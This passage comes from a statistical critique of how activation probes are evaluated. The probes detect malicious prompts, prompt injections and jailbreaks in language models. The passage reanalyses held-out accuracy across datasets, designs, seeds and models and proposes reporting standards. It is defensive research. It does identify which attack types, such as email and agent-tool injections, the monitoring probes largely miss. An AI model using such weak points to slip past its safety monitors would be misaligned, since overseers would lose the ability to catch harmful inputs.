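What the probe predicts also affects which sources contribute a lot of variation. If it predicts jailbreak success, changing the language model also changes the share of examples labeled as successful and often the amount of usable training data.

### Datasets and probe designs

*Latent Undertow* gives the accuracy of five probe designs on each held-out dataset, all on Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the datasets contain both malicious and benign prompts, which gives 35 scores with a mean of 74.4%. The sum of squares measures how much they vary:

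total = Σ (score − overall mean)² = 15,143

dataset = 5 × Σ (dataset mean − overall mean)² = 11,411

design = 7 × Σ (design mean − overall mean)² = 344

remainder = total − dataset − design = 3,388

The dataset therefore accounts for 75% of the variation and the design for 2%. The interaction between them, together with noise, accounts for 22%.

AgentDojo, the set of attacks on tool-using agents, accounts for 73% of the remaining variation. Average accuracy on AgentDojo is 21.4 points below the overall mean, and the MLP's average accuracy is 2.6 points above that mean. Adding both differences to the overall mean gives a predicted accuracy of 55.6% for the MLP on AgentDojo, but its actual accuracy is 84.0%. The linear probe's accuracy on AgentDojo is 26 points lower than the same calculation predicts.

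| Datasets included | Dataset | Design | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mixed datasets | 75% | 2% | 22% |
| Without AgentDojo | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Without AgentDojo and BIPIA | 97% | 0.1% | 2% |
| All 29 datasets | 77% | 0.4% | 23% |

On the five datasets left in the third row, every design averages between 84.0% and 85.0% accuracy, so a developer who tested only on those would conclude that the design hardly matters. In the full collection, four datasets (xLAM, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and LLMail) account for 82% of the differences between designs on the same dataset. All four consist of emails or material for agents that use tools.

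Design accounts for a small share of the variation because no design is much better than the others on average. The choice can still matter, since the best design in these results depends on the attack. Each of the five designs is the most accurate on at least one of the seven mixed datasets. The MLP is best on AgentDojo and worst on BIPIA, while the linear probe is best on SafeGuard and worst on AgentDojo.

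Sampling error across the seven test sets would account for less than 1% of the remainder. Deepset, the smallest set, has 546 prompts, so its accuracies have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the standard errors for the other sets are smaller. The effect of random seeds is harder to rule out because the researchers trained every design with a single seed.

These percentages describe one table and would change with a different selection of datasets or designs. For example, adding one very poor design would raise the share of the variation due to design.

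### The same comparison with AUC

Accuracy at a fixed threshold can be low because the probe ranks prompts poorly or because the threshold is misplaced. A misplaced threshold can have a particularly large effect on AgentDojo and BIPIA, where 99% and 95% of prompts are malicious. If a shift pushes every score below the threshold, accuracy falls to 50% on a balanced dataset but to about 1% on AgentDojo. Squaring the differences gives such falls even more weight.

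On the other datasets, the linear probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it ranks prompts. It is 75% to 77% accurate on Qualifire, Deepset and Jayavibhav. But when the researchers set a separate threshold for each dataset to allow 1% false positives, the probe catches 14% of attacks on Qualifire, 34% on Deepset and 45% on Jayavibhav.

*Latent Undertow* gives only the mean and standard deviation of each design's AUC across the seven datasets, so we can't repeat the full calculation, but we can separate the design's share of the variation from the rest. The design accounts for about 8% or 9% of the variation in AUC, depending on how the researchers calculated the standard deviation. That is about four times its share of the variation in accuracy, so accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 probably hides part of the difference between designs.

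The standard deviations also show that the interaction between dataset and design isn't only a threshold effect. If the two effects were additive, every design's AUC would vary equally across datasets, but the standard deviation is 0.057 for the attention probe and 0.164 for the linear probe. At a 1% false positive rate, the designs' average recall ranges only from 39% to 46%, while the linear probe's recall on individual datasets ranges from 0.5% to 93.5%.

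### Datasets and language models

Fomin publishes complete scores by dataset for only two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. When logistic regression is applied to the final layer of each, the dataset accounts for 85% of the variation in scores over 17 datasets, the model for 0.1% and the remainder for 14%. The larger model's average is only 1.2 points higher, but it scores 22 points higher on Yanismiraoui, the multilingual jailbreak dataset, 34 points lower on InjecAgent and 21 points lower on BIPIA.

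This probably understates the effect of the language model, because both models come from the Llama family. Fomin's pooled AUCs range from 0.829 to 0.920 across the four main models. The LLMail score for the 70-billion-parameter model comes from only 299 prompts, compared with about 10,000 for the smaller model.

Changing the layer or token position within one model can affect results as much as changing the model. In the table, the typical change is the root mean square of the changes on the 17 datasets, so gains and losses don't cancel.

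| What changes | Change in average accuracy | Typical change on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 8B: layer 31 to layer 27 | +0.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 8B: logistic regression to neural network | −0.9 | 7.2 |
| 8B: end of user's turn to last marker | +0.3 | 12.1 |
| 8B: logistic regression to distance from class averages | −3.8 | 13.2 |
| 70B: layer 50 to layer 79 | +4.4 | 12.3 |
| 8B to 70B, final layer of each | +1.2 | 12.8 |

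The distance classifier assigns a prompt to the class whose average activation is nearer, after adjusting for how much activations vary in each direction. The accuracy of Fomin's main Llama-3.1-8B probe typically differs by 23 points between two datasets. The dataset has the largest effect, but several ordinary choices by the researcher can shift the score on a single dataset by about half as much. These choices hardly change the average across datasets, so their effect would not show in a paper that reports only averages.

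The effect of the classifier can also depend on the language model. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe on sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features had an overall accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 81.8% for the probe on ordinary activations. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was more accurate, at 76.2% compared with 68.3%.

The InjecAgent results show an interaction between attack type, classifier and model. The SAE probe caught all of the InjecAgent attacks on both Llama models, which was one percentage point more than the ordinary probe on Llama-3.1-8B but 71 points more on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B.

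For jailbreak success, the language model seems to matter much more. In the same calculation on the average held-out accuracies from Kirch and colleagues, which cover five models and three classifiers, the language model accounts for 86% of the variation and the classifier for 2%. Without Ministral, the language model's share falls to 59%. These accuracies are averaged over attacks, so the calculation leaves out the effect of the attack and its interactions. Even so, we should expect the language model's share to be larger here, because the model also determines the labels, the balance of the test sets and the number of successful attacks available for training.

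### Two models with equal familiar scores

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found a difference between language models that didn't appear on familiar data. They trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harmful prompt, such as employment scams and weapons, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. Each probe learned from the activations at every token of only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless Alpaca prompts. The prompts were labeled by harmfulness, so the experiment doesn't measure refusal.

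On familiar data, the probes' mean accuracy was about 90% on Llama and 89% on Qwen, and their mean AUC was 0.97 and 0.98. The researchers combined the 55 probes into one classifier that uses their highest score, and tested it on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems. On Llama, accuracy on HarmBench was high at the middle layers and fell at the earliest and latest ones. On Qwen, it was much lower overall and varied widely between layers, because the classifier labelled too many harmful prompts as safe. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give numerical values for Qwen.

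The classifier uses the highest score from its 55 probes, so it misses a prompt only if all of them miss it. However, the probes were nearly copies of each other, so a shift that lowers one probe's score on HarmBench would lower most of the others too. At all but one of Llama's layers, a single direction captured at least 95% of the summed squares of the 55 weight vectors. The probes on Qwen were also similar to each other, though less so.

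Shah and colleagues suggest that Llama may have a stronger concept of harmfulness. In a separate experiment, they pushed activations along the main direction to make the models safer. The success rate of AutoDAN attacks fell from 94% to 50% on Llama but stayed at 100% on Qwen. This fits their explanation, but a simpler one is that ten prompts per category were enough to find a useful direction on Llama and not on Qwen. They report no AUC for HarmBench, so a misplaced threshold could also explain some of the gap.

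### Seeds

A seed fixes the random choices made in training, which can include a classifier's starting weights, the order of the examples or the split between training and test data. Papers that report "variation over seeds" don't always vary the same things.

For logistic regression on fixed data, the seed should make almost no difference. With labels y of +1 or −1, training minimises

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + λ|w|²

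where λ sets the penalty on large weights. This function is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, and the penalty ensures that there is a single best w. Training that runs to completion therefore reaches the same probe from any starting point. Fomin's procedure is deterministic for this reason, and the identity of the datasets fixes the LODO folds too.

Without a penalty on the size of its weights, a probe that perfectly separates its training data can always lower the loss by increasing them, so the result depends on when training stops. Stopping early can have a similar effect even with a penalty.

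Neural probes have no such guarantee, because their loss can have many minima. Consistent with this, Kramár and colleagues found that their attention probe varied more between seeds than their linear probe.

Even a linear probe can vary when the data are resampled. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports results for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, using three seeds that also changed the data splits. The standard deviation of the AUC was below 0.02 on ten of 11 models, but it rose to about 0.20 on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B when probes were transferred between datasets. A standard deviation that large would make a single transfer result close to meaningless, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of it.

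The false-positive rate can vary between seeds even when the AUC is stable. *TRACE* (2026) gives results for a detector of unsafe text across three seeds, which changed both the data split and the training. On Qwen3-8B and the WildGuard data, the AUC was 0.975 with a standard deviation of 0.001. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate was 3.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. On another dataset, S-Eval, it was 6.1% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The researchers kept one learned component of the detector fixed, so retraining everything might increase the variation.

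Small test sets can exaggerate these differences. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0 to 6.4 points over three seeds for probes that detect grammatical structure. Its accuracies are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 examples, so each example would change accuracy by about two points.

Batch size is another source of noise, because it affects a language model's arithmetic and can slightly change the activations for the same prompt. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), these changes were at most about 3% of the activation's length at the prompt. By the twentieth token of the reply, about a quarter of the comparisons differed by more than 30%. Probes that read only the prompt should therefore be less affected. The researchers report effects such as a 0.47-point change in accuracy, but say they would need to retrain probes with several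 seeds to judge whether that is large.

None of these seed measurements comes from a leave-one-dataset-out test of malicious-prompt probes. Seeds would have to change a typical score by about 12 points to explain the whole remainder in the first calculation, which seems implausible for the five datasets where all the designs have similar scores. On AgentDojo, accuracies range from 22% to 84%, and we can't tell how much of that range would remain after retraining.

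### Underspecification

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues used the term underspecification for a problem that affects much of machine learning. A training procedure can return many classifiers that do equally well on familiar test data but behave differently on new data. Details such as the random seed can therefore determine how a classifier behaves in use.

Low seed variance is not evidence that a probe will behave predictably on a new attack. If a linear probe has more weights than training prompts, there are directions u for which u·x is zero on every training activation x. Replacing the weights w with w + u changes no training score, but it changes the score of a new prompt by u·x, which can be large. The training data therefore don't determine which of these probes to use. Logistic regression returns the same one every time because its penalty on large weights selects a single solution.

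Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured this effect on a large scale, training over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. Their metric checks how much the average quality of the answers rises when the least certain ones are discarded. A score of 1 matches a perfect ordering and 0 matches a random one. Two versions of one probe, which read the model's attention patterns and had one or two layers, gave these results on Llama-3.1-8B for short answers:

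| Training data | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Several others, test dataset left out | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.08 | −0.36 |

The two versions were equal on familiar data but more than 0.4 apart after training on a different task. Stacey and colleagues found that the spread between seeds also grew as the test data became less familiar, to about 0.05 for averages over three test sets, so seeds alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The gaps were only 0.20 and 0.04 on Gemma-2-9B, so the size of the effect also depended on the language model.

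These probes predict correctness rather than harm, but malicious-prompt probes can behave similarly. When Fomin projected out the 16 directions that best identify the dataset, average accuracy fell by only 1.75 points, but recall rose by 21 points on LLMail and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Ten random projections of the same size barely changed the average. Two probes with similar averages can therefore make very different errors on particular attacks.

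### Effects that nobody has separated

The largest term is the dataset effect. Holding out a dataset for testing also removes it from training, so a low score may mean that its attacks are hard to detect or that nothing left in the training data resembles them. Fomin partly tested this by leaving out whole categories. Accuracy on direct harmful requests was 71% when either AdvBench or HarmBench was left out alone, but 45% when both were left out. Accuracy on LLMail instead rose by 10 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were left out with it.

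The effect of the language model is confounded with the choice of layer. Fomin used LODO accuracy to choose a layer for each model, and Shah and colleagues found that accuracy on HarmBench depended strongly on the layer. A difference between two models, each probed at a single layer, could shrink or reverse at other layers.

For jailbreak-success probes, nobody has separated the effect of an attack's novelty from the effects of its success rate and the grader's errors. That would require test sets with the same share of successes for every attack and model, and labels from several graders for each reply. The published comparisons of graders measure how closely the graders agree on success rates, but do not retrain the probes on each grader's labels.

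How much the scores depend on the property being detected is also unknown. The studies of malicious prompts, refusal and jailbreak success used different prompts and mostly different models, so comparing their scores can't show which property is easiest to detect on a new attack. Showing that would require training all three kinds of probe on the same activations and testing them on the same held-out attacks.

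## How results should be reported

The main studies of these probes report different kinds of uncertainty for their scores, so a narrow interval in one paper and a wide one in another may measure different things, even when the probes are similar.

| Study | What accompanies the score | What it treats as varying |
|---|---|---|
| Kirch and colleagues | standard error for each held-out attack | prompts within one attack |
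| Fomin | 95% interval for pooled AUC | prompts in a fixed set of datasets |
| *Latent Undertow* | standard deviation | five random folds, or seven held-out datasets |
| David and Fomin | sign, paired and equivalence tests | nine datasets, some counted several times |
| Kazei | standard deviation, and the lead over a text-only classifier | five random folds |
| Wang and colleagues | no interval for accuracy on unseen datasets | nothing |

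### Sampling prompts or sampling datasets

Fomin's confidence interval for the AUC of the Llama-3.1-8B probe runs from 0.911 to 0.915. It comes from DeLong's method, which estimates how much an AUC would change with a new sample of prompts if the 17 datasets and the trained probes stayed the same.

*Latent Undertow* gives the linear probe a mean AUC of 0.814, with a standard deviation of 0.164 over seven held-out datasets. If we treat those seven as a random sample, the 95% interval for the mean is

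0.814 ± 2.447 × 0.164 / √7 = 0.66 to 0.97

where 2.447 comes from Student's t distribution for seven observations. This interval estimates how much the mean might change with seven other datasets of the same general kind.

The two intervals come from different collections and different versions of AUC, so a comparison within a single set of scores is easier to interpret. Fomin's probe has a mean accuracy of 80.6% when each of the 17 datasets counts equally. The 95% interval is 80.1% to 81.0% if only the prompts are treated as a sample, but 72% to 89%, or 18 times as wide, if the datasets are treated as the sample.

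Fomin's test of removing the directions that identify datasets has the same problem. The average loss beyond that from removing random directions has a bootstrap interval (found by repeatedly resampling the data) of 1.63 to 1.78 points. The effects varied so much between datasets that an interval this narrow must come from resampling prompts rather than datasets.

A developer usually wants to know about the next attack, and an interval for the mean doesn't answer that either. The interval for one new dataset is wider:

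0.814 ± 2.447 × 0.164 × √(1 + 1/7) = 0.39 to 1.24

An AUC can't exceed 1, so these seven results are compatible with anything from worse than guessing to perfect ranking on the next dataset. The attention probe has a mean of 0.918 and a standard deviation of 0.057, which gives a lower limit of 0.77. Both calculations assume that AUCs follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. AUCs near 1 don't, so the limits are only a guide.

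All the dataset intervals also wrongly assume that the datasets are a random sample of future attacks. *Latent Undertow* used these seven only because they contain both labels, and future attackers will favour methods that existing defences miss. Fomin adds that leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) understates the problem when the datasets share a method of construction, and can err in either direction when they don't resemble real traffic. The t-interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

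Held-out datasets can also overlap with the training data. Fomin reports a 10.5% rate of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts. The paper claims that leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing eliminates this leakage, but a prompt that appears in two datasets stays in the training data when only one of them is left out. Removing the duplicates before testing would fix this.

### A comparison in mismatched units

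*Latent Undertow* contrasts a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 under LODO with one of 0.01 under ordinary cross-validation, but the two figures use different metrics and units. The LODO figure is a fraction, equal to 25 to 30 percentage points of accuracy. The cross-validation figure comes from an AUC of 99.80% ± 0.01%, so it is 0.01 percentage points of AUC.

On the same scale, the standard deviation of the linear probe's AUC is about 0.0001 under cross-validation and 0.164 under LODO. This is more than a thousandfold increase, compared with the 25- to 30-fold increase implied by the published comparison. Because the error makes the difference look smaller than it is, the paper's conclusion that the choice of held-out dataset dominates still holds.

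The larger factor also comes partly from the design. Each random fold contains about 33,700 prompts from a similar mixture of all 29 datasets, and an AUC of 0.998 has almost no room to vary.

### One paired comparison

Two probes tested on the same held-out datasets tend to score poorly on the same ones. Subtracting one probe's score from the other's on each dataset removes the effect of this shared difficulty from the comparison. David and Fomin publish the scores needed to do this for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without added text that asks the model to classify the message as malicious or benign.

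| Dataset left out | Malicious prompts | AUC, no text | AUC, with text | Change in AUC (points) | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 203 | 80.0 | 90.9 | +10.9 | +24.6 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 80.9 | 91.1 | +10.2 | +20.6 |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 89.2 | 94.0 | +4.8 | +36.6 |
| Jayavibhav | 1,004 | 95.4 | 93.5 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 91.7 | 96.1 | +4.4 | +24.7 |
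| Qualifire | 795 | 92.3 | 95.3 | +3.0 | +24.8 |
| Mosscap | 2,000 | 82.8 | 83.9 | +1.1 | +26.7 |
| SafeGuard | 620 | 97.1 | 97.7 | +0.6 | +5.2 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 98.3 | 99.6 | +1.3 | +16.7 |

The mean change in AUC is 3.8 points, and the nine changes have a standard deviation of 4.3. The paired interval is

3.8 ± 2.306 × 4.3 / √9 = 0.5 to 7.1 points

If we compared the two columns as unpaired samples, the interval would be −2.2 to 9.8 and we couldn't rule out a loss. The paired interval for recall is 10 to 29 points.

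A single dataset can still distort a paired interval. The classification text does better than a text that only asks the model to read carefully on eight of the nine datasets, with a mean advantage of 4.3 points, but the interval of −0.8 to 9.3 includes zero. Its 20.5-point lead on Mosscap raises the mean but raises the standard deviation even more. Without Mosscap, the mean falls to 2.2 points, but the interval narrows to 0.1 to 4.4 and no longer includes zero. Mosscap shouldn't be dropped for this reason, but listing all nine differences lets readers see its effect.

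A sign test counts how often a difference is positive, so one extreme value can't dominate it, but it assumes that the differences are independent. David and Fomin found 22 gains over no text in 27 comparisons, but the gains come from only nine datasets. They also count 38 wins in 52 comparisons with the "read carefully" text, where most datasets appear six times, once for each combination of three models and two classification texts.

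Both results hold if we average over the models and texts and repeat the tests with one difference per dataset. Naming the harm beats no text on all nine datasets, which has a one-sided probability of 0.002 if the text makes no difference. The classification texts beat "read carefully" on eight of nine, but the evidence is much weaker than published, with a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.0006.

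Showing that two methods perform equally well requires an equivalence test, because a large p-value in a test for a difference may only mean that the study was small. David and Fomin set a margin of two points and checked whether the 90% interval for the paired difference between their two classification texts fell within it. On Llama the interval is −0.8 to 1.2, so the texts count as equivalent with a margin of two points but would not with a margin of one. Researchers should therefore justify the margin before they see the data.

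### Resampling datasets, then prompts

A nested bootstrap allows for both kinds of sampling at once:

1. Draw as many datasets as the study has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn dataset, draw malicious and benign prompts with replacement, keeping the original number of each.
3. Compute the metric for each drawn dataset and take the mean. For a comparison, use the same draw for both probes and take the mean difference.
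4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The procedure reuses stored scores, so it needs no retraining. With only seven datasets, its interval would be about a quarter narrower than the t-interval, so the t-interval is the safer choice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends closely related methods for language-model benchmarks: standard errors that account for groups of related questions, and paired differences between models.

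Adding prompts does little to narrow such an interval. In Fomin's data, prompt sampling accounts for less than 1% of the variance between datasets, so even unlimited prompts would leave the interval at about 72% to 89%. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many datasets.

The data from Kirch and colleagues need a different bootstrap because every attack rewrites the same 300 requests, so an unusually easy request can raise the score on every held-out attack. The bootstrap should draw attacks and requests separately and include every drawn attack's version of each drawn request. The published error bars account only for variation among the prompts for each attack. Kirch and colleagues call these bars an upper bound on the standard error, but the formula leaves out any variation from retraining the probe on a new sample.

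Variation between random seeds should be reported separately from variation between datasets. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) advises varying as many sources of randomness as possible, including the data split as well as the seed. A study of held-out attacks could train each neural probe with, say, ten seeds per fold, report the typical standard deviation between seeds on the same dataset, and then average over seeds before calculating the spread between datasets. A single standard deviation across all runs would not show how much variation comes from each source, and treating ten seeds on seven datasets as 70 independent results would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

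### Choosing a layer without the held-out attack

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that a method for handling unfamiliar data is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because researchers can't use the unfamiliar data to choose them. Fomin cites their work as a source for LODO, but used LODO accuracy, which depends on every held-out dataset, to choose the layer and token position for the comparison between models.

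We can roughly estimate how much this can matter from Fomin's results for seven settings on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the four best settings, with each dataset weighted equally.

| Layer and token | Mean, all 17 datasets | Mean without LLMail | Recall on LLMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 27, end of user's turn | 81.4% | 81.2% | 84.0% |
| Layer 31, last marker | 80.9% | 84.2% | 29.1% |
| Layer 31, end of user's turn | 80.6% | 81.2% | 71.4% |
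| Layer 27, last marker | 79.0% | 82.4% | 24.1% |

The setting with the highest mean over all 17 datasets is layer 27 at the end of the user's turn, which catches 84% of LLMail. But a developer who had never seen LLMail would choose using the other 16 datasets and pick layer 31 at the last marker, which catches 29%. If we choose the setting for each held-out dataset using the other 16, the overall mean falls from 81.4% to about 78%, mostly because of LLMail.

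This is an approximation, because the probes tested on the other 16 datasets had LLMail in their training data. A strict version would leave out two datasets at a time, one for choosing the setting and one for testing. With 17 datasets there are 136 such pairs, so comparing seven settings would take 952 extra probes. Fomin reports that logistic regression takes minutes per fold. If each took three minutes, the extra probes would take about two days on one machine.

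An easier solution is to fix the layer in advance. Fomin does this for the main Llama results by using the final layer, and Kirch and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging over all layers.

### Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

*Latent Undertow* defends a fixed threshold of 0.5 because it requires no information from the held-out dataset. That is a good reason not to tune the threshold on test data, but it doesn't make 0.5 the right value. Fomin found that the best single threshold for all the held-out predictions was 0.01, which raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. Finding this value required the held-out labels.

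A developer can set a threshold from the training sources alone by scoring each benign training dataset with a probe that didn't train on it, then choosing the threshold that flags 1% of these prompts. The developer then applies this threshold unchanged to the held-out dataset and reports the recall and false-positive rate there. *Latent Undertow* instead resets the threshold on each held-out dataset, so its recall figures apply to a developer who already has labelled benign prompts from the new source.

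Recall at a 1% false-positive rate also depends on how many benign prompts there are. AgentDojo has about 50 in that study, so a single false alarm would exceed 1%, and the reported figure is actually recall with no false alarms. Deepset has 343, which allows three false alarms, but the true false-positive rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%. With 2,000 benign prompts and 20 false alarms, the range is about 0.65% to 1.5%.

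Recall is almost meaningless without a false-positive rate. A text detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of the direct harmful requests in Fomin's collection but also flagged 82% of the benign prompts.

### What to compare the probe with

Papers that report a probe's score on unseen data should also report the score of a text-only classifier trained and tested on the same folds. Wang and colleagues tested their word-counting classifier only on familiar data, so it doesn't provide this comparison. Fomin compared the probe with detectors that other organisations had trained on other data. That comparison helps a buyer choose a detector, but it can't isolate what the activations add.

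On Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei's refusal probe outperformed the strongest text-only baseline on the main dataset, but the difference was within the variation between folds. The probe's accuracy alone wouldn't have shown this.

When a probe is compared with a language model prompted to act as a judge, the result can depend on the wording of the prompt. Fomin tried four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B. Recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. A wording with three worked examples caught 46% of the injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68% at 3.4%. Testing only one wording could have made the probe look much better or much worse by comparison.

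### A reporting checklist

| What to report | How | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Every held-out attack | score, number of positives and negatives, and accuracy of always guessing the more common label | Fomin, except for the guessing baseline |
| Worst case and spread | lowest score for attacks and for benign sources separately, with the standard deviation | per-dataset results in *Latent Undertow* |
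| Ranking and operating point | AUC, with recall at a fixed false-positive rate | David and Fomin |
| Threshold | chosen on training sources, with the false-positive rate reached on new ones | Kramár and colleagues, who used separate validation sources |
| Comparison of probes | difference on each dataset, with an interval or test that counts each dataset once | differences in David and Fomin |
| Uncertainty | interval from resampling datasets, then prompts | the 72% to 89% interval above is a simpler version |
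| Seeds | spread between seeds on the same test data | Kramár and colleagues |
| Layer and token | fixed in advance, or chosen without the held-out attack | Kirch and colleagues |
| Text-only baseline | same training data and same folds | Mishra and colleagues |

The lowest score tends to fall as a study adds datasets, so the minimum over 29 datasets isn't comparable with the minimum over seven. Studies of jailbreak-success probes need to report the number of successes for each attack. Kirch and colleagues chart each attack's success rate in an appendix, but their figure of held-out accuracies includes only a random-guess baseline, so readers can't tell from it whether an accuracy of 80% is better than always predicting failure.

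### The cost, and the need for averages

Most of this takes little compute once researchers have stored the activations. Kirch and colleagues used about 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor to generate and label five models' replies, and about 50 hours for all their probing and intervention experiments. Adding seeds and folds only requires retraining small classifiers. Finding more independent datasets is much harder. LODO would also take a lot of compute for a detector that requires fine-tuning a whole language model for every fold, as Fomin acknowledges.

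A stronger objection is that a developer has to install one probe, and choosing it requires combining the scores. But any average gives each attack a weight, and the usual weights have little to do with the developer's decision. *Latent Undertow* weights its accuracies by dataset size, which largely reflects limits the researchers set to keep the collection manageable. With these weights, multi-max is the best design, at 82.1% compared with 81.0% for attention. If every dataset counts equally, attention is best, at 81.3% compared with 79.6% for multi-max.

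The paper rejects equal weights, arguing that sampling noise in the smallest datasets would dominate the average. The smallest dataset has 25 prompts, and its noise adds at most about a third of a point to the standard error of a mean over 29 datasets, while differences between the datasets contribute about five points for the linear probe. Noise in small datasets is therefore a poor reason to avoid equal weights, although there is no particular reason to think equal weights represent real attacks.

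Reporting results separately for each attack lets developers weight the results for their own application. In *Latent Undertow*, the linear probe catches 79% of LLMail's email injections and flags 26% of harmless Enron emails, while the attention probe catches 23% and flags 35%, so the linear probe is better for an email assistant. The attention probe looks better for a general chatbot, because it catches 64% of HarmBench and flags 4% of OpenOrca's ordinary instructions, while the linear probe catches 43% and flags 39%.

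Attackers can also shift the mix of attacks toward the types a probe misses, which is an argument for judging probes by their worst case. By that measure the two designs are nearly equal. The attention probe's lowest detection rate is 23%, on LLMail, and the linear probe's is about 21%, on AgentDojo. Both rates are too low for either probe to be the only defence.
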